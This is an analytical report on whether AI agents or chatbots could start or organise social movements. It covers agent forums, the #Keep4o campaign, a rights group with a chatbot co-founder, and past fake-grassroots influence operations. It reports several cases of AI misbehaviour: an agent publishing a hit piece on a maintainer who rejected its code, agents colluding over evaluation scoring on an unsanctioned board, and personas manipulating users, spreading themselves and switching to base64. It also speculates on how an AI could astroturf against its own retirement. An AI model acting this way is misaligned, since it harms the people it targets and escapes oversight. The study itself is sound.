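A movement in Diani's sense needs a network of people who interact and share an identity. If agents formed something similar, they should respond to one another and keep coming back. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4 per cent of post authors never commented under their own posts. Only 3.3 per cent of interactions were reciprocal, compared with 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Among agents that had acted at least five times, 92.7 per cent had stopped by the end of the study, although the study counted an agent as stopped if it had been silent for more than the final two days.

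Some forums lasted much longer than most of their members. One forum in *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), called "agents", was active for 18 weeks and had 5,579 participants, 60 per cent of whom first posted in the second half of that period. Human movements also replace their members, so turnover alone does not rule out a shared purpose. But *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026) tracked the top 50 words in each of 20 Moltbook forums, and word use did not persist significantly more than chance in any of them.

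*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) offers some evidence on the other side. Across about 185,000 active agents, activity and popularity followed many of the same statistical patterns as in human communities, such as a few participants producing much of the content. But these patterns describe how crowds distribute their attention, and a crowd can show them without having a common cause.

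The most direct evidence about a common cause comes from *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (Cha and Kim, 2026), a study of two weeks of posts from April and May 2026. Cha and Kim looked for posts that spoke for AI agents as a group and did at least two of three things: claim that agents share a situation, contrast them with others such as humans or AI companies, or say what agents are owed or what threatens them. Only 26 of the 227 authors in the main analysis wrote any such post, and two authors wrote 44 per cent of them.

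A few prolific advocates are normal, since a small number of organisers do most of the framing in human movements too. But these advocates do not seem to have gained a following. Posts about events such as court rulings and security breaches drew 27 to 60 per cent more comments than other posts, while adding a claim about agents as a group made no difference. The classifications are uncertain, because an AI model made them and a second model confirmed only 19 of the 50 claims it checked. Cha and Kim also could not tell whether the prolific accounts had prompts that favoured this kind of writing.

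### The agent that accused a programmer of prejudice

In February 2026 an agent went further than posting on a forum for other agents and publicly criticised a person who had refused its code. The OpenClaw agent, called MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change to make matplotlib, a free Python tool for drawing charts, slightly faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, refused it. The project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had set this task aside to help beginners learn. As Willison (2026) recounts in a post on *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent replied with a link to its blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. It later published an apology.

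In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog. This is one person's impression of people who chose to comment, but it suggests that a complaint of discrimination against an AI can win human sympathy within days.

According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward* (2026) reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog frequently about its work. When people commented on the agent's code, the operator usually told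 it something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent was invited to edit the file, and the operator did not know when "Don't stand down" had first appeared. The agent had also spent some time on Moltbook early on.

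Shambaugh estimated a 75 per cent chance that the agent had acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human had been posing as an agent. The evidence for autonomy is that the submission, the attack and the apology all came within 59 hours of continuous activity, and that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them by hand. But nobody has been able to verify the operator's story, and the operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

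Even if the agent acted alone, it was not obviously campaigning for AI systems in general. Its assigned job was to contribute code, and the charge of prejudice was an argument for accepting that code. It made no further attacks after apologising. An agent pursuing an assigned task could still start a campaign for AI interests by accident. For example, an agent told to keep a chatbot's customers loyal might try to do so by organising them against the chatbot's retirement.

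Agents have also co-ordinated in large numbers to serve a task. An August 2026 investigation by the AI evaluator METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that a main motive was tied to how their evaluation was scored (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

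### Imitation, passing preferences or lasting aims

The simplest explanation for agents' talk of rights is that they imitate human writing. Ethan Mollick, who researches AI at the Wharton School, told NPR that AIs learn from Reddit and science fiction, and so "know how to act like a crazy AI on Reddit". A commentary in The Wire similarly argues that the overworked agents only reproduced language patterns from their data. Imitation would explain why some of their demands suit humans better than machines, such as a "Right to Idle", which would help a tired worker but has no clear benefit for an agent.

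Alternatively, agents may have unstable preferences that only some situations bring out. The overwork experiment offers some support for this, because the researchers assigned the working conditions and gave the agents no political instructions, yet the agents' answers still shifted. However, the researchers accept that the agents were in a sense role-playing, and a model playing an exploited worker would give the same answers as one that briefly preferred a fairer system.

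Role-play can also include actions. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* notes that models in Anthropic's safety research have used blackmail to reach their goals in some scenarios, and suggests that they were probably acting out a persona that fitted the situation. Seeing a model protect itself in one dramatic scenario is therefore weak evidence that it would do so elsewhere.

The third possibility is that agents have aims that persist when their circumstances change. These cases show little sign of that. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9 per cent of Moltbook agents never posted in a community that matched their profile, which would be odd for agents devoted to a cause. But none of these studies was designed to find persistent aims, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

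A better test would check whether agents pursue the same aim across contexts, without prompting, even when doing so hurts their performance on the assigned task. Researchers could give one model unrelated jobs, such as bookkeeping, translation and travel booking, with a different personality file each time and no notes carried over. Nobody would mention AI rights. During each job, the agent would come across a petition against retiring an AI model, and helping to circulate it would take time and lower the agent's score. In a comparison group, the petition would be about saving a local bus route.

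If agents ignored both petitions but wrote passionately about AI rights whenever someone asked, imitation would be the best explanation. If they gave up points for the AI petition only after frustrating work, or only when given a rebellious personality, that would suggest their preferences depend on context. Agents with a lasting aim would give up points for the AI petition in job after job, whatever the personality file said, and would do so much less often for the bus route petition.

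Researchers would need to clear the agents' files between jobs because an aim can also persist there. If an agent added "oppose model retirements" to its SOUL.md file, later sessions would read the line and could act on it for months, even if the underlying model had no such aim. People receiving the agent's emails might not be able to tell whether the aim came from the file or the model. If it came from the file, the agent's owner could end the campaign by deleting the line. An aim that came from the model would remain after the deletion, and could also appear in agents belonging to thousands of other owners.

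## Have chatbots already turned users into campaigners for AI?

A chatbot can influence what people do by talking to them, even if it has no lasting aim and can't send an email. In 2025 many Reddit users began posting poems, manifestos and demands for AI rights that their chatbots had largely written. Thousands of people also protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model first released in May 2024, and some were still protesting in October 2026.

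The Reddit users come closer to a movement started by chatbots, but the evidence about them is thin. Researchers have documented the campaign for GPT-4o much better. Its supporters are real people campaigning to keep the model available, but no evidence shows that the model organised them.

### What spiral personas did

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) calls a chatbot character a "spiral persona" if it claims awareness and urges its user to help it spread. The name comes from the spirals that recur in these characters' writing. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise around the start of April. Nearly all of them traced back to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. Lopez suspects that an update to the model on 27 March caused this. A better-known update, which OpenAI reversed because it made the model flatter users too much, came in late April, too late to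 explain the rise.

Lopez described a typical case month by month, but warned that the timing and order vary. In April a user comes to believe that their chatbot has "awakened". In the few transcripts Lopez found, the user had often started by pasting in a prompt from the internet meant to produce this effect. Lopez tried some of these prompts on ChatGPT 5, a later model, and they worked about half the time.

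In May the user introduces the persona on Reddit, usually in several forums about AI sentience. The post opens with a few words from the user, followed by a long statement in the persona's voice about its own existence. These pairs of users and personas call themselves "dyads" and sign their posts jointly. The user posts less about earlier interests, and the chatbot soon writes most of the account's comments.

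By June, these pairs of users and chatbots had started projects. Some wrote "seeds", which are prompts meant to produce similar personas in other people's chatbots. Some saved "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail for it to reappear in a new chat or on another company's model. Others opened a subreddit, a Discord server or a website, or published manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the training data of future models. Some pairs campaigned for AI rights and made much the same demands as each other. Lopez was most comfortable with these campaigns and thought the personas involved were generally more honest.

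In the most extreme accounts, by about July, the user has stopped writing. AI text appears more often and in more forums, and when moderators remove it, users create new forums for it. There, two personas may hold long conversations while their users copy the messages back and forth. In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, an encoding that most people cannot read. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to preserve life and avoid violence.

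No person or AI appears to have directed any of this. But seeds partly avoid the difficulty of recruiting strangers, because the invitation comes from a chatbot the recruit may already talk to every day.

### How strong is the evidence?

Lopez read hundreds, possibly thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and searched entirely by hand in case an AI helper sabotaged the search. Lopez had no control group and did not report how many accounts reached each stage or how many user-chatbot pairs chose each project. Because Lopez looked for accounts that fitted the pattern, the search cannot show how common the pattern is among chatbot users.

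It is also weak evidence about who is susceptible. Lopez lists the strongest predictors as heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness, neurodivergence or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. To confirm these predictors, a researcher would have to compare these users with people who talked to GPT-4o just as much but never encountered a spiral persona.

The shortage of transcripts is the most serious gap in the evidence. Whether chatbots turned users into campaigners depends partly on who first proposed the campaign, and public posts rarely show that. Because most of these users did not seem like people who would start such projects, Lopez infers that the personas took the lead. That is reasonable evidence of influence, but a user who asked "How can I help others like you?" would leave the same public record as one whose chatbot raised the subject.

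Lopez reports that the phenomenon declined noticeably from August 2025, and thinks this was probably because OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August. But paying users regained access within days, so the removal alone does not explain a lasting decline. GPT-5 had also become the default, so fewer people would use GPT-4o without choosing it. Some users had recovered earlier, most often because the chatbot lied to them too blatantly.

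### Altruists or hosts?

Lopez called most of these relationships parasitic because the personas reinforced users' false beliefs and spread through those users' posts. The comparison does not require intention, since biological parasites do not plan. Lopez thought the behaviour had most likely emerged without a plan, through personas that were not usually malicious.

A commenter on the post replied that the users might simply be misguided altruists who post strange text because they believe it will help a sentient being in trouble. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people and makes them build large halls, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true.

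Lopez agreed that the users were acting mostly from altruism and curiosity, but answered that the chatbots had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. Lopez compared them to an ant infected by a mind-altering fungus, which might feel happy about it but is still a host. If altruism and curiosity were their main motives, many of the users were independent in the sense that matters for a movement, even if a chatbot had misled them. It is much less clear how many would have carried on after the flattery stopped.

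*Persona Parasitology*, a reply that extends the biological comparison, argues that the parasite is a pattern of information and that the persona is only a symptom of it. A persona could then plead sincerely for peaceful coexistence while the pattern behind it spread in ways that harmed users. The reply predicts that advocacy of AI rights will be among the features that survive as personas pass from one model to another. If that is right, a campaign for AI rights could spread without any model having a lasting aim. *Persona Parasitology* also predicted that distinct strains would develop for different platforms and audiences, and said it would count against the theory if the phenomenon still looked uniform in late 2026.

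A commenter on that reply suggested a simpler mechanism. If developers train a model to win users' approval, and vaguely spiritual talk keeps some users chatting for hours, the model will learn to produce such talk for those users.

Lopez also treated the personas' shared themes as possible evidence of what AI systems want, because the themes seemed to arise independently with different users. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) objects that the models learned from largely the same text, and that users published the personas' words where other people and later models could pick them up. It proposes training two otherwise identical models, one with the spiral material written since April 2025 and one without, and asking each one neutral questions about the gap between chats. It also suggests that the user and the persona often produced a story together that flattered them both.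 This fits the public evidence better than the idea that a chatbot recruited a passive host, though it still gives the chatbot a large role.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Protests spread within hours under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of these subscribers had asked for more time to move their work to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

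In September, users noticed that ChatGPT was answering some emotional messages with a different model even when they had selected GPT-4o. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed this and described it as a safety measure. Families had also begun suing OpenAI, and seven lawsuits filed in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could mean about 100,000 people. Campaigners replied that the figure was misleadingly low because free users could not select GPT-4o and the system kept moving others to GPT-5. They also felt betrayed because, according to the #Keep4o Community's *On the impact of removal, the failure of replacements* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October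 that the company had "no plans to sunset 4o" and had promised plenty of notice.

A petition that supporters had started in April 2025, before the first removal, had now passed 20,000 signatures. Some users posted screenshots of their cancelled subscriptions. On 10 February, in a *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), the organisers described themselves as a global coalition of users and developers and announced a formal campaign against OpenAI. The company retired the model on 13 February as planned.

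The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), found the campaign still active on 11 October, eight months after GPT-4o was retired. The main petition had 23,930 signatures, and supporters had held a small vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters. In July a coalition called opensource4o, led by an Austrian digital rights organisation, had asked OpenAI to publish the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a copy. On 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba made a narrower proposal, to release the weights as an archive.

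The campaigners' demands had shrunk over time. They first wanted the model back, then wanted OpenAI to stop substituting another model for it, then asked for its weights, and finally asked only for a promise not to delete the weights. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not responded, and counted the model's restoration in August 2025 as the campaign's only victory. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the model will leave OpenAI's API, through which developers still use it, on 14 January 2027, which will give campaigners another occasion to protest.

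#Keep4o has done enough to count as a small social movement. It has lasted more than a year and makes demands of a company that has refused them. Its supporters have circulated petitions, issued press statements, formed an association and held a vigil. They share an identity and put up with some mockery for it. One of them wrote on X that staying was not stubbornness, delusion or illness.

The campaign's size is harder to judge. If Fortune's estimate is right, the petition has about a quarter as many signatures as GPT-4o had daily users shortly before it was retired. That would be remarkable for any cause, but people could sign without being daily users, and signing takes little effort. A separate petition to release the model's weights, launched in February, had only 472 signatures by October.

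### Why people joined

Two studies of posts on X suggest that people joined for several reasons, including love of a chatbot. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025, around the time of the first removal. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13 per cent described practical dependence, such as relying on it in a creative business. Some posts did both, and 59 per cent fitted none of the study's categories.

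Lai also examined how private disappointment became protest. One user wrote that being able to pick "who I talk to" was a basic right. The language of rights appeared in 27.7 per cent of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 14.9 per cent of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made claims about rights. Grief and talk of friendship had no such clear link to rights claims.

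The result fits the idea of a suddenly imposed grievance. But Lai detected both loss of choice and rights language by searching for words, and the two subjects are close enough that some overlap is unsurprising. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, so a few frequent posters could have affected the percentages.

Lai suggests that attachment encouraged protest in another way. A customer who dislikes a product can usually switch to a competitor, but many of these users thought their companion existed only in GPT-4o. One said of a persona called Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." These users could not take their companions to another company, so pressing OpenAI was the only way to get them back.

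*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), a much larger study of the later months, covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement in February, then declined but did not stop. Of the 57,419 posts clear enough to classify, 10.9 per cent were mainly about collective action, such as circulating petitions, compared with 15.3 per cent about OpenAI's conduct and 14.9 per cent about people's experiences with the model.

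Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 per cent its style and the quality of its answers, 29 per cent users' rights, and 28 per cent the lack of an equal substitute. A post could count towards two reasons. Wu classified the posts using GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. So far Wu has reported checking only how the reasons were classified, using a sample of 200 posts, so the other percentages are less certain.

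### Whose interests did the campaign serve?

Most campaigners argued from their own interests. Of the posts that made a demand in Wu's study, 46 per cent were calls for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, 42 per cent were calls for access to GPT-4o, and only 12 per cent were claims about rights and welfare. This last category combines the rights of humans, users and AI systems. It makes up about 6 per cent of all the classified posts, and an unknown share of those concerned the model.

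The campaign's own documents have a similar emphasis. In May 2026, the #Keep4o Community asked OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying users or sell it as an add-on with a daily usage limit. The group's main arguments were about accessibility, broken promises and revenue, and it called the proposal a business model. Supporters of the petition *Open Source GPT-4o* described the model as a lifeline for neurodivergent people, veterans, bereaved people and people with insomnia.

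Some supporters did speak for the model. Another petition, *Save GPT-4o* (2026), demanded that OpenAI not delete the model, and its organisers signed on behalf of "users, developers, researchers, and companions". One post in Lai's sample said "We are a family. We all want to live", though the writer may not have meant to include GPT-4o.

People can also serve an AI's interests without intending to. The table compares what users would gain from the main demands with what GPT-4o would gain if it has interests.

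| Demand | What users would gain | What GPT-4o would gain, if it has interests |
|---|---|---|
| Restore it in ChatGPT | The model they know | Continued operation |
| Sell a frozen version with daily limits | The same model, safe from updates | Continued operation without further change |
| Stop switching users to other models | The model they selected | More conversations |
| Publish the weights | Copies that OpenAI cannot withdraw | Survival, though anyone could alter it |
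| Promise not to delete the weights | A chance that it returns | Preservation, but no operation |

None of these would give GPT-4o legal rights, a say in its own treatment or the power to refuse a task. Users and model would both benefit from continued operation, so the campaign could serve AI interests without anyone discussing them. Their interests could also conflict. If GPT-4o had interests and disliked playing someone's partner every night, selling a frozen version to its most devoted users might be the worst outcome for it, and few campaigners would have reason to notice.

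OpenAI's competitor Anthropic has taken some steps to consider its models' stated preferences. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interviewing models before retiring them. After retiring Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users and gave it a blog, because the model had said in its interview that it wanted to continue writing. #Keep4o's supporters cite this policy as a precedent, and future campaigners can demand that other companies adopt it.

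### Did GPT-4o do any of the organising?

Lopez wrote that GPT-4o had "inspired" the campaign that brought it back in August 2025, and wondered whether this had been entirely luck. But people also campaign to save theatres and railway lines, so the campaign alone doesn't show that GPT-4o organised it. GPT-4o would count as an organiser only if it had at least suggested protesting, written the appeals or directed supporters to one another.

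Some of this probably happened on a small scale. Users with spiral personas were already posting GPT-4o's writing, and many people in those communities grieved when the model disappeared, so some of its text very likely appeared in the protests. Neither Lai nor Wu tested who had written the posts. GPT-4o in ChatGPT could not contact strangers or run an account by itself, so its users would have had to do both.

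Supporters formed a coalition and drafted new proposals after 13 February, when most users lost access to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which suggests that people were sustaining the campaign. However, some supporters could still reach the model in other ways. One of them, BlueBeba, held a live video conversation with it in October.

OpenAI could investigate whether GPT-4o encouraged the protest against its retirement by comparing it with GPT-4.1, which the company retired from ChatGPT on the same day without provoking a comparable campaign. With suitable privacy protections, its researchers could examine conversations from the two weeks before the retirement and count how often each model mentioned the retirement before the user did, and how often it suggested a petition or a public post. If GPT-4o did these things much more often, that would be evidence that it encouraged the protest. If both models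 rarely did them, users' attachment to GPT-4o would be a better explanation.

Until someone does this, #Keep4o is best understood as a human campaign about an AI. It shows that people can become committed defenders of a model because it is pleasant to talk to and is then withdrawn. An AI organizing a movement would only need to find the people who already feel that loyalty.

Similar complaints are appearing about other products. In a forum post titled *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a user of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited #Keep4o's submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and applied its arguments to Gemini. In November 2026, another group of ChatGPT users started a petition against the retirement of a voice feature, *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026). Its organisers cite user choice and accessibility, and want the older voices kept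 alongside the new ones.

### A rights group with a chatbot co-founder

The United Foundation for AI Rights, or UFAIR, campaigns more directly for AI interests. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it in December 2024 after long conversations with a GPT-4o persona called Maya. The idea came from those conversations, according to *Debate About AI Rights and Welfare Includes Concerns About Mental Health Risks* (Crouse, 2025). UFAIR names Maya as a co-founder.

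Futurism's *Everybody Hurts* reports that UFAIR claimed to consist of three humans and seven AIs, and to have formed at the AIs' request. Maya wrote many of its blog posts, in whole or in part. UFAIR is therefore the clearest case of a chatbot helping to start an organisation for AI rights. But a human had to register it, speak to reporters and decide that Maya's requests justified starting an organisation. Without seeing the conversations between Maya and Samadi, nobody can tell whether Maya proposed the group or agreed enthusiastically when Samadi did.

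In an October 2025 press release, UFAIR (2025) said that its work covered more than 15 countries and that its coalition of human allies and AI systems was growing. This is the group's own account, and a few people with internet connections might be enough to work across 15 countries. A Stanford University directory entry, CodeX TechIndex's *United Foundation for AI Rights*, listed UFAIR as an active organisation based in Houston in August 2026 but gave no membership figure. The only count of its members is still the 2025 figure of three humans and seven AIs, and three people are far too few to be a movement by themselves.

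### How many people might join?

Surveys give a rough idea of how many people might sympathise with a larger campaign. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, questioned 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 for its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey. In 2023, one in five believed some existing AI systems were sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI.

The rights question asked people to suppose that an AI was sentient, so someone could agree and still think that ChatGPT deserves no rights. The people with the most direct reason to campaign for current systems are those who agree and also think sentient AI already exists. They make up at most one in five respondents, since that is the share who think sentient AI already exists.

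Other questions give very different totals. In 2023, Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, on a scale from 1 to 100. Two thirds chose something above the lowest point. That includes people with only a slight doubt, which rarely leads anyone to give time to a cause. People who used ChatGPT more often tended to give higher ratings. Frequent use may make people more likely to see a mind in it, or people who already see one may talk to it more.

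A 2024 survey by Noemi Dreksler, Lucius Caviola and colleagues compared 838 members of the American public with 582 AI researchers. The median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by the end of 2024, and a 30 per cent chance by 2034. More people supported welfare protections for such systems than opposed them, but this support was far weaker than support for protecting animals or the environment.

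These surveys predate #Keep4o, and opinion may have changed since. They still show that people's beliefs about AI tell us little about whether they will campaign for it. One in five American adults is more than 50 million people, while fewer than 24,000 people anywhere had signed the main petition for GPT-4o. Even a user who thinks GPT-4o is only software may campaign for it because it helped them finish a novel. An organiser looking for supporters would probably learn more by asking who used a particular model every day than by asking who believes AI can feel.

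Any such organiser would also face a larger movement with different aims. In March 2026 a coalition that included unions and religious groups published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which warns against replacing people as workers, caregivers and companions. Combs (2026), in *'Pro-human' or 'sick conspiracy'?*, described a related assembly in Washington in September, where campaigners urged policymakers to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". Hunter (2026), in *Photos*, reported that hundreds of critics of AI protested at AI companies' offices in San Francisco in July, and KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) covered a nationwide protest in October for a freeze on rapid AI development.

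The two causes are compatible on some points. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 69 per cent of respondents supported a ban on developing sentient AI, and a person could want both that ban and protection for any sentient system built anyway. But a campaign to keep a model running, or to remove limits on what AI systems may do, would seek nearly the opposite of a freeze. The opposing side also has the support of unions and congregations, so it can already use bloc recruitment, as the civil rights movement did.

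## What have fake grassroots campaigns achieved?

The campaign for GPT-4o had thousands of real supporters and, as far as anyone knows, no hidden organiser. Fake grassroots campaigns usually have a hidden organiser and attract few real supporters. Their sponsors have filled hashtags, comment sections and a government inbox with messages from invented citizens.

An AI orchestrator could easily start with a fake grassroots campaign, so past campaigns of this kind are the closest available evidence of what one might achieve. They produced enormous output but had very little measurable effect, except where sponsors paid to recruit real people. They are weaker evidence about future AI campaigns than they first appear, mainly because most of the sponsors never wanted members.

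### How investigators grade an operation's reach

The number of posts is a poor measure of an operation's success, since operators can post as much as they like. In *The Breakout Scale* (2020), Ben Nimmo, who has investigated influence operations since 2014, proposed grading them by how far their content travels. The grade depends on how many platforms the content appears on and how many communities see it, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Platforms include newspapers, broadcasters and celebrities' statements.

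The scale has six categories, inspired by the system for tropical storms. The examples in the table come from Nimmo's later chapter in Smith, Bateman and Jackson's *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022).

| Category | How far the content spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another and that nobody else reposts |
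| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before mainstream media covered it |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically | A 2017 Los Angeles Times article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
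| Five | Celebrities or politicians repeat it | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presenting documents that Secondary Infektion had leaked |
| Six | It causes action in the real world, such as a change of policy, or a credible risk of it | The storming of the US Congress on 6 January 2021 |

Operations can jump several categories at once. Secondary Infektion spent years in Category Two before Corbyn's press conference took it to Category Five. Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, posted one video on a Facebook page with no followers and promoted it through accounts whose profile pictures were all cartoon cats. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another to 1.7 million followers. An operator who keeps posting gets many chances to be lucky in this way, and AI agents can keep posting very cheaply.

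Nimmo designed the scale to measure potential impact, reasoning that content cannot influence people who never see it. It is a much weaker measure of whether anyone joined. A group of 120 people who kept meeting after a takedown could be in Category One if nobody else had heard of them, while a false rumour that a pop star repeated would be in Category Five even if it gained the campaign no members.

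### Russia's Twitter campaign in 2016

Researchers have measured the effects of one Russian operation unusually closely. Before the 2016 US presidential election, staff of the Internet Research Agency, which had close links to the Russian government, posed as Americans on social media. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) matched the survey answers of 1,496 American Twitter users to the posts in their timelines.

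Exposure to the Agency's posts was concentrated among a small share of users. Eady and colleagues estimated that about 32 million Americans had at least one of the posts in their timelines during the eight months before the election, but 1 per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of all exposures, and 10 per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In their sample, 1 per cent is about 15 people.

Other political posts also far outnumbered the Russian ones. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 35 posts from politicians and 106 from national news media. The median user had no Russian posts. The posts also went mostly to people who needed little persuading, since strong Republicans had about nine times as many in their timelines as Democrats or independents.

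Eady and colleagues then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their minds more during the campaign. They found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's opinions on eight policy issues, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in their voting. A measure that also counted people who left their first choice for a third party or stayed at home showed no meaningful relationship either. For votes cast, the estimate was a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Donald Trump, the candidate the Agency favoured. The 90 per cent interval ran from 1.15 points against Trump to 0.78 points in his favour, so the estimate is consistent with no effect.

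The study was not an experiment, and it covered only the text of posts on one platform. A few heavily exposed people also had a large influence on the estimates. Its main limitation for understanding movements is that it measured opinions and votes, but not whether anyone volunteered, donated or joined a group. By election day, 75 to 80 per cent of exposures came through retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that people already followed. This hints at participation, since the Agency had persuaded real users to pass its messages on, but retweeting takes even less commitment than signing a petition.

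### Millions of fake comments on net neutrality

Other fake campaigns try to influence an authority rather than the public. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission invited public comments on whether to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing down websites or charging companies for faster speeds. It received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to The Republic's *NY AG*.

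More than 8.5 million of the fake comments came from the internet providers' side, through a $4.2 million campaign by Broadband for America. That is about 49 cents per comment. Common Dreams (2021) lists AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast among the group's members. The Attorney General traced most of the remaining fakes to one college student, who supported net neutrality and had used automated software to submit millions of comments.

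Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that Broadband for America hired six "lead generators", companies that collect people's contact details for marketing, to find real supporters by offering prizes such as gift cards. The prizes were selective incentives in Olson's sense. But nearly all the companies made up the responses instead, which Broadband for America had not asked them to do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021) reports that they copied names and addresses they already held, and that one used information stolen in a data breach.

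BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* reports that the outlet's own investigation exposed much of the fraud in 2019, two years after the repeal, and that the Attorney General published her findings in May 2021. She found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud, but criticised them for ignoring warning signs. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The whole campaign had cost slightly less than that.

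The commission repealed the rules, as the sponsors wanted, but the comments were probably not the reason. Fortune (2021) quotes internal documents that described the aim as giving the commission's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal, which suggests he had already decided on it.

An AI orchestrator that wanted to stop a model's retirement could do the same for far less than 49 cents a comment. It might even succeed if the company or regulator was looking for an excuse to agree, but it would have no movement afterwards. When the net neutrality dispute returned to the courts and Congress, Broadband for America could not ask its 8.5 million commenters to turn up, because they had never agreed to take part.

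### When sponsors recruit real people

Some firms do deliver real participants, which is what Broadband for America had ordered. Edward Walker studied these firms for *Grassroots for Hire*, using interviews, surveys and public records. Large companies hire them when they face regulation, protests or controversy, and some advocacy groups now pay them to do their organising too. The firms typically look for people likely to agree with the client, contact them, and make it easy for them to call a legislator or attend a hearing.

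These firms are the best evidence that a hidden or distant sponsor can produce real political participation. Their method fits what the Dutch peace movement's figures suggest about recruitment. The firms increase the share of sympathisers who are contacted and make it easier to take part, but they rely on motivation that people already have. AI agents could do most of this work, including finding likely supporters, telephoning them and helping them write letters. The participants would be independent people expressing their own views, so deleting fake accounts would not remove them.

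Walker's finding that covert astroturf methods often fail supports the same conclusion. A sponsor who recruits supporters openly has less to hide than one who invents them.

It is less clear that paid recruitment can produce a lasting group. Clients usually pay for letters before a vote and have little reason to keep the letter-writers in touch with each other afterward. They may even prefer not to, since people who meet regularly can develop demands of their own. An AI orchestrator trying to build a movement would have to introduce the participants to each other and let them make some of the decisions, which these clients seldom pay for.

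### What operations have done with AI

In 2024, AI companies began publishing reports on influence operations they had found among their own users. The case closest to AI orchestration appeared in April 2025, when Anthropic described an operation that used its model Claude to run more than 100 political personas for paying clients. Claude wrote the personas' posts and decided when each persona would comment on, like or share real users' posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their posts went viral.

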